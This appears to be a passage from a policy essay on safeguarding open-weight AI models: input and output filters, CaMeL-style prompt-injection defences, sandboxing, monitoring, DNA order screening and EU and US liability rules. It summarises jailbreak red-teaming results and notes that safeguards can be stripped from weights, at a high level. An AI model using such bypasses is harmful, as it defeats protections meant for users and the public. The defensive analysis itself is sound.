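A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can protect it in similar ways. Customers can reach the model only through the company's service, so their requests and the model's answers have to pass through any safeguards the company adds. OpenAI wrote in its gpt-oss model card that companies might need to add safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted service. Casper and colleagues list the safeguards that developers of closed models use, including filters, identity checks, monitoring and enforcement of acceptable-use rules. A company hosting an open model can apply all of them.

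An input filter examines each request before the model receives it, and an output filter examines the answer before the customer sees it. The best public measurements come from closed models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained both kinds of filter on artificial examples generated from written rules about which subjects to allow. When they tested a version of Claude with 10,000 artificial attacks, the filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, a difference that could be due to chance, and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

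An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week. In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that refused 0.05% of real traffic. A service with 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 38,000 of them at a rate of 0.38%, and 5,000 at 0.05%. If only a few hundred requests a day are dangerous, almost all the requests the filter blocks are still harmless.

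These figures come from the company that built the filters and sells the model. The filters were designed mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a deployer worried about other risks would need different rules and new tests. But the method does not require secret weights, since such a filter can work from the text alone.

Filters are less suitable for hidden instructions, which may look like ordinary text. A deployer can instead limit what the model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed a system called CaMeL that separates the user's request from outside material. One model receives only the request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the web pages or emails but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before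 sending or changing anything. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with a guarantee that the policy held, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Honest users bear the loss of seven percentage points and may also have to approve some actions themselves. The guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, so it depends on someone writing a good policy. Still, this kind of control resembles the memory protection that stopped the usbliter8 bug from mattering in Apple's later chips. In both cases, the faulty part can still malfunction, but restricted permissions limit the damage.

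Isolation applies the same idea to the computer on which the model's tools run. The deployer lets the tools access only certain files and network addresses. This can be more convenient than asking the user before every risky step. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that isolation had reduced such questions in its programming tool by 84% in its own use, though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

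Monitoring catches some of what the other measures miss, but often late. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a spying campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, closed the accounts and notified the victims, but a few intrusions had already succeeded. Monitoring also requires the operator to examine what its customers do, which is one reason some customers prefer to run an open model themselves.

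These protections don't constrain someone who runs the weights alone. Apple's Secure Enclave is a barrier because it holds a key the attacker needs, whereas an open model works just as well without a filter around it. For this reason, Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of safeguards specific to open weights, though they call them very valuable to release alongside a model.

### Screening DNA orders

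Even if nobody can control how a person uses a model at home, it may still be possible to control access to what they need next. A model's advice on making a dangerous virus is only information. To act on it, a person would need materials, equipment, skill and, in many cases, DNA made to order. The companies that make DNA can therefore check orders for dangerous sequences without knowing whether a model was involved.

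A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence. Software does the comparison, and a specialist reviews the matches. Many harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, so some matches are false alarms, and vaccine researchers may need the dangerous sequence itself. Screening causes delays, paperwork and slightly higher prices for honest customers.

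Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common screening procedure. The consortium has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening would not necessarily stop 80% of dangerous orders, because someone planning harm would not choose a supplier at random. The estimate also covers only companies that fill orders, not laboratories that make DNA on their own machines. Those machines screen sequences only if the manufacturer has built screening in.

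Much of the screening has been voluntary. A 2024 US framework required it only for purchases made with federal research money. In May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, and its AI plan in July called for screening at all institutions with federal research funding. The plan also proposed that companies share information about suspicious customers, since one company cannot see what another has been asked to make. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024.

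The screening software can have flaws too, but its makers can repair them. A team led by Microsoft found that widely used tools missed some potentially dangerous sequences designed with AI (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Science*). The team told the makers and the authorities privately, and the makers developed patches before the paper appeared. The updated tools caught about 97% of the sequences that the team thought most likely to work, though it did not make the proteins to check whether they were dangerous. The team also withheld the most sensitive details and let an independent biosecurity organisation decide who could see them.

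This repair went much better than a repair to a published model could. When a DNA company updates its screening, the new screening covers every order placed with it afterwards, including orders from people who have old weights with the safeguards removed. Attackers cannot refuse the update, because the company runs the software.

DNA screening helps only with biological misuse that depends on buying DNA. It does not stop someone from using a model to write malware or make sexual images of children, because neither requires a delivery from a supplier. For hacking, the nearest equivalent is to repair and monitor the systems that attackers would target. Thousands of separate organisations have to do that work, and some have equipment that nobody can repair, like the Siemens controllers.

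## What the vendor owes when a product cannot be fixed or recalled

Protections outside a flawed part leave much of the work to customers and other companies. The vendor may still owe something, and its possible duties are of five kinds:

- Care before release means looking for flaws, and limiting the harm they could do, while the vendor can still change the product.
- Notice means telling the people at risk about a flaw in terms they can act on.
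- Support means supplying repairs for a stated period.
- Replacement means exchanging the flawed product for a sound one or returning the price.
- Compensation means paying for harm the flaw has caused.

A vendor that cannot perform one of these duties can still owe the others. Medtronic could not repair its MiniMed pumps, but it could warn patients and send them new ones. For open-weight models, support and replacement are almost the same, because the developer does both by publishing a corrected version.

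Notice, support and replacement go to whoever holds the product. The victim of someone who misuses an open-weight model may never have had a copy, so only compensation and care taken before release can help that person.

### What vendors did for products already sold

Neither Nintendo nor Apple appears to have offered to replace the consoles and phones it had already sold that had a flawed boot ROM. Owners who wanted a device without the flaw had to buy one. Other vendors did replace products that nobody could repair, though Yubico seems to have done so for one flaw but not another.

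Both of Yubico's flaws came from Infineon's cryptographic library. In 2017 researchers found that the library generated some keys so badly that an attacker with enough computing power could calculate the private key from the public one. Yubico offered free replacements for the affected security keys, but it seems to have made no such offer in 2024 over EUCLEAK, the second flaw.

| Product | Replacement offered for units already sold | What it took to cause harm |
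|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | None known | The console and a cable |
| iPhones with a flawed boot ROM | None known | The phone and a cable, plus a cheap circuit board for usbliter8 |
| YubiKeys affected by EUCLEAK | None known | The device, a probe and technical skill |
| YubiKeys affected by the 2017 flaw | Yes | A public key and computing power |
| MiniMed pumps | Yes | A radio near the patient |
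| Intel Pentium | Yes, eventually to anyone who asked | An ordinary division |

In this small group, vendors offered replacements when owners could be harmed even if they had kept the product safe. Medtronic's defibrillators are an exception. They too could be attacked by radio, but replacing one required surgery.

Cost probably mattered as well. The MiniMed recall concerned about 4,000 American patients. Replacing 15 million Switches at the 2018 price of about $300 would have cost $4.5 billion, more than nine times what Intel set aside for the Pentium. Nintendo would have spent less than that, because its own cost per console would have been lower and many owners would have kept their old console because they could modify it.

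Owners have difficulty getting compensation for a flaw that nobody has yet used against them. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, a group of American car owners complained that they had paid too much because hackers could take control of their cars. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017. Nobody had hacked their cars, and the court considered the alleged loss of value too speculative.

### American rules for medical devices

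Medical devices have the most developed rules on these duties. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, better known as section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, took effect in March 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that applies to sell one must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will work with outsiders who report them
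- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and make updates available
- list the device's software components, including open-source ones.

By law, the manufacturer must issue updates to repair known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify, and must do so "as soon as possible" for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

The FDA's current guidance on this law is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February to replace a June 2025 version. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor and made mainly to match new quality management rules. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still treated the February guidance as the latest version in June. The guidance is not binding, but failing to meet the law's own requirements on processes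 and updates is a prohibited act.

The FDA broadly interprets the ability to connect to the internet, counting radio links, USB ports, and the magnetic coils through which a doctor's programmer communicates with an implant. A new defibrillator or insulin pump with a radio would almost certainly qualify. The law applies to an older product only if its manufacturer needs a new submission to modify it.

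Section 524B requires the manufacturer to make updates available, but Abbott's slow progress showed that making them available does not get them into patients' devices. The guidance goes further, recommending that manufacturers state how quickly they can deliver updates to devices and describe the whole delivery route, including equipment that someone else controls. It also recommends that they assess each software version still in use, since patients with an old version face different risks.

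A manufacturer can use the list of software components to identify which products to check when someone finds a flaw in a shared component. A similar list would help deployers who use a model derived from several others. But a software list would not have exposed the danger in usbliter8, because the faulty USB controller was hardware.

The FDA expects manufacturers to tell users when support will end and warn them that the risk is likely to increase afterwards. A manufacturer can therefore still have a duty to notify users after it can no longer repair the device. Section 524B does not require free replacement or compensation. An older part of the same Act, section 518, lets the FDA order a manufacturer to notify patients and, in narrower circumstances, to repair, replace or refund the device.

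None of these rules covers model weights as such. A company that builds an open-weight model into a medical device has to meet them for the whole device.

### When responsibility passes to the hospital

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published guidance in April 2023 on legacy devices, which it defines as devices that cannot reasonably be protected against current security threats. A new device can therefore be a legacy device, and an old one that still receives updates may not be.

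The IMDRF divides a device's life into four stages and assigns work to the manufacturer and the healthcare provider, usually a hospital, in each.

| Stage | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Design for security and plan how long support will last | Ask about security and support before buying |
| Support | Supply patches and report vulnerabilities | Install the patches and protect the network |
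| Limited support | Supply what it still can, and say what it cannot | Add protections and plan a replacement |
| End of support | Have warned the hospital in advance | Accept the remaining risk or stop using the device |

This guidance is for regulators and industry and is not binding by itself. Its approach seems fair for a large hospital, which can put an old machine on a separate network or stop using it, but it works less well for a patient at home. The FDA recognises in its guidance that patients, hospitals and repairers differ in how much they can do about a risk. When a manufacturer transfers a risk to users, the FDA suggests testing whether those users can carry out the necessary steps.

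An open-weight developer could state at release how long it will publish corrections, and keep a public list of known flaws after that period ends. It should also check whether an ordinary deployer can follow its safety instructions. A warning that companies "may need to add safeguards" is of little use to a small company that cannot build or test them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies similar ideas to most other connected products. It is in force, but as adopted it requires manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities only from 11 September 2026 and to meet most of its other requirements only from 11 December 2027. It excludes medical devices because they have their own rules.

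The European Union's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) sets out the manufacturer's main duty, which is to assess a product's security risks and take the result into account from planning through maintenance. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the manufacturer supplies it and must be able to receive security updates where applicable. That last condition could allow a boot ROM, whose code nobody can update, but the manufacturer would still have to justify the design in its risk assessment.

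Support must normally last at least five years, or for as long as the product is expected to be in use if that is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy the product. They could then compare support periods between products instead of finding out later when support ends.

The reporting duty also covers older products. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, and it must inform affected users. However, the Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The duty therefore does not apply when people unlock their own Switch, or when they misuse open weights in the most common way, by removing the safeguards from their own copy of a model.

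Published weights might be outside the Act for a more basic reason: they may not count as software. The Act covers hardware and software products, including components sold separately, and defines software as computer code. A file of weights consists of numbers that code reads. A regulator could treat a download that also contains configuration files and executable code as software, but the status of the weights alone is uncertain. If a company builds the model into an app or a robot, the Act covers the finished product.

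The Act covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, which does not include giving it away without monetising it. Hosting alone does not make a site the software's supplier. The Act also has lighter rules for "stewards", which are organisations such as foundations that support open-source software for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but face no fines.

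These exemptions may not cover open-weight models. A company may publish weights for free while charging customers to use the same model on its servers, and it is unclear whether this counts as monetising the weights. The Act's definition of open-source software also requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Many open-weight releases leave out the training code, and some have licences that forbid certain uses.

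Even if the Act applied to a model, it would cover only some of the flaws. Hidden instructions and backdoors are security vulnerabilities. Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous, but it does not make the model's own system insecure.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through laws that each member state has to pass. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume either point in some cases, for example when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

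The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a company's lost income. It expressly treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book or bare source code. Weights are a file of numbers, which makes them resemble information, but they also determine what a system does, as software does. A court would probably find it easier to treat a working AI system as a product than to treat the weights alone as one. It might instead treat the weights as a component of that system, since components can be intangible.

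Open-source software is exempt if its developer made or supplied it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds this software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim against the company but not against the volunteers who developed the software. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) criticises the directive's focus on "economic operators", which does not distinguish companies selling finished products from people developing components before any sale. The exemption answers part of this criticism, but it may not protect a small start-up that publishes weights to attract customers.

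For a product that nobody can recall, the directive's treatment of control matters most. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that appeared only after the product left their hands. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the product is still within their control, which includes being able to supply updates. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an update but cannot install it, so a court would have to decide whether publishing is enough to count as control. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not responsible when an owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied.

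A person who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer for these purposes, so a company that strips the safeguards from a model and sells the result may be liable. The original developer may also be liable, because a third party's act does not reduce liability for damage that a defect also helped to cause. The injured person would have to show that the original model was defective. It is unsettled whether people are entitled to expect safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, especially when the developer has warned that they won't.

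The starting date is also somewhat uncertain. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, before the new rules apply. If someone downloads a copy in 2027, courts may have to decide whether the developer placed that copy on the market in 2027 or in October 2026.

### What a recall order could achieve

The European Union's AI Act directly covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and its preamble mentions direct downloads as one way of supplying them. The Act therefore applies to the published weights of such a model, but not to those of a small model built for a single task.

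Developers who use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model do not have to prepare some of the documents that other developers must. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, which gives outsiders some information but far less than the data itself would. *Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft of Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), criticises this exemption as a missed chance to demand openness about datasets.

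The relief does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the European Union. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a non-compliant provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not seem to have used the recall power yet.

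The Act defines recall only for AI systems, not for models. Recalling a system means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. No developer can do any of these to a copy on a stranger's computer, so a workable order would have to specify steps that the developer can take.

The easiest step for the developer of a flawed open-weight model is to stop distributing it. This keeps careless new users from finding the model where they would normally look, but when developers have tried to withdraw models before, other people have quickly reposted copies. The developer could also warn deployers, explain the flaw and offer a corrected version. This would help against a backdoor but hardly at all against deliberate misuse.

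Removing hosted copies is hard because the order binds the provider, not the sites that host copies or the people who own them. Nintendo could have GitHub remove thousands of copies of Yuzu because it had a legal claim against the code. A developer that released its model under the Apache 2.0 licence, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has granted everyone an irrevocable right to copy it. The developer can ask a site to remove the model, and the site may agree, but the developer cannot use copyright to force it to. Authorities would need separate legal grounds to act against the site, and European authorities have limited power over sites outside Europe.

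A recall could therefore reduce accidental use and reach large deployers, but it could not retrieve the model. The power to restrict a model is more useful before the weights are public. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the condition for systemic risk, and it can learn this before training ends. If the provider first offers the model only through an API, the Commission has some time to examine it while it can still be withdrawn. Mistral's preview of Large 4 lasted 23 days, which would leave little time for an investigation and a dispute over its findings.

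### Whether responsibility follows control

Open-weight developers can argue that they should not answer for what other people do with a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for harm that they could have prevented through choices they controlled.
2. After release, the people who modify, deploy and use the model control those choices, and the developer does not.
3. Responsibility for later harm therefore passes from the developer to them.

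*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, defends a more careful version in which each party is responsible for what it controls. Buytaert holds developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. Hosting sites are responsible for showing where files came from and checking that nobody has altered them. Companies that build products are responsible for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse.

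The first premise is plausible, but control has to include a real ability to act. A small company can decide whether to deploy a model but may have no way to find a backdoor in the weights. It would be unfair to hold the company responsible for missing a backdoor that the developer's own experts missed. But the company can easily limit which files the model may delete, and should be held responsible if it doesn't.

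The second premise is true only of choices made after release. Before then, the developer chose the training data and the tests and decided whether to publish. If one of those choices caused the harm, giving up control later does not change that. The conclusion also assumes that only one party can be responsible at a time. Under the Product Liability Directive, several companies can be liable for the same damage, and the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

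The argument is much stronger where a person deliberately commits a crime. Buytaert points out that someone can use Drupal to run a fraudulent website, and nobody would hold Drupal's developers responsible just because their code made the site possible. If every maker of a general tool had to answer for every crime committed with it, few people would risk publishing anything. This reasoning is convincing for fraud, which criminals can commit with many tools, but less so if a model supplies the one thing a would-be attacker lacked and its developer had good reason to expect that.

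Buytaert accepts this exception. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Blocking a release may not reduce the danger if an equivalent model is available from another country.

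One of his examples shows why giving something away does not always end responsibility. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer later causes a crash. Although the bar has no control over the car, it is liable because it could see the danger when it could still have refused to serve the customer.

### Whether giving up control calls for more care

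A second argument starts from that earlier choice:

1. People should take more care before an act if it could cause serious harm that they will be unable to limit afterwards.
2. A developer who publishes weights knowingly gives up most of its ability to limit harm.
3. The developer can reduce the danger before release at reasonable cost.
4. The developer therefore owes more care than a company that offers the same model only on its own servers.

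In a well-known 1947 American negligence case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Losing the ability to correct a mistake increases the harm.

Suppose a flaw causes harm *h* each month. A company that hosts the model repairs it after *t* months, so the total is *ht*. An open-weight developer publishes a correction at the same time, which ends a share *u* of the harm, while the rest continues until people abandon the model after *T* months. The total is then

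*h*[*t* + (1 − *u*)(*T* − *t*)].

If the repair takes one month and people use the model for 36, the flaw causes 1*h* of harm in a hosted model. In an open model, it causes 9.75*h* if the correction ends three quarters of the harm, and 36*h* if attackers ignore the correction. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same flaw can justify much more testing before an open release than before a hosted one. If attackers could easily use another model instead, *h* is smaller for both companies. The absolute risk may then be too small to justify expensive precautions, but the ratio between the two amounts of harm does not change.

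The second premise is hard to dispute, since OpenAI warned about this loss of control when it released gpt-oss. The third is weaker, because tests of altered models have no common standard and filters on training data do not always work. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only after giving credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They suggest that government AI safety institutes help develop thresholds and testing methods. Without these, a company can withhold a model it considers too dangerous while a competitor publishes a similar one after very little testing.

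Current American law may reward the less careful choice, because the least reversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. Nobel and colleagues explain that a developer who publishes weights "as is" can argue that it did not legally cause what others did later, and that it could not have included safeguards that nobody can remove. Courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. A developer that keeps control may find these arguments harder to make. Higher standards at release would correct this incentive.

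Nobel and colleagues warn that liability could lead developers to avoid safety tests or keep the results secret, because injured people can use published results as evidence in court. They suggest legal protection for disclosures that help outsiders examine a model. That protection should cover the honest publication of results, but not a decision to release a model despite alarming results.

The best objection to broad liability is that small developers, such as students and volunteer projects, cannot pay for the tests, lawyers and insurance that a large company can. Nobel and colleagues fear that such liability would drive these developers away and leave the largest companies with even more power. US courts might also treat publishing weights as protected speech, but they have not settled the question.

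A duty that depends on how dangerous a model is would avoid much of this problem. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, one sixteenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Its developer would not face the stricter rules because of size alone, though the Commission can still designate a model for other reasons. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained for one dangerous purpose could be more dangerous than a large general one.

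The harder case is a small developer who modifies a powerful model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, that developer generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would usually have no duties under this part of the Act. The threshold exempts thousands of harmless hobbyists, but also someone who deliberately makes a dangerous model easier to misuse. Other laws might apply to that person, for example if they sell the altered model or help commit a crime.

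Nobel and colleagues consider placing more responsibility on companies that host models or use them in products. Courts could hold a host liable for misuse it could have foreseen and prevented, and deployers could have to review a model's documentation and known vulnerabilities as thoroughly as their product's risks warrant. These companies can bear such duties better than most volunteers can, but heavy duties could lead hosts to remove useful models and deployers to avoid open ones. The duties also wouldn't affect someone who already has the weights and runs them alone. The original developer could have influenced that person's use only before release.
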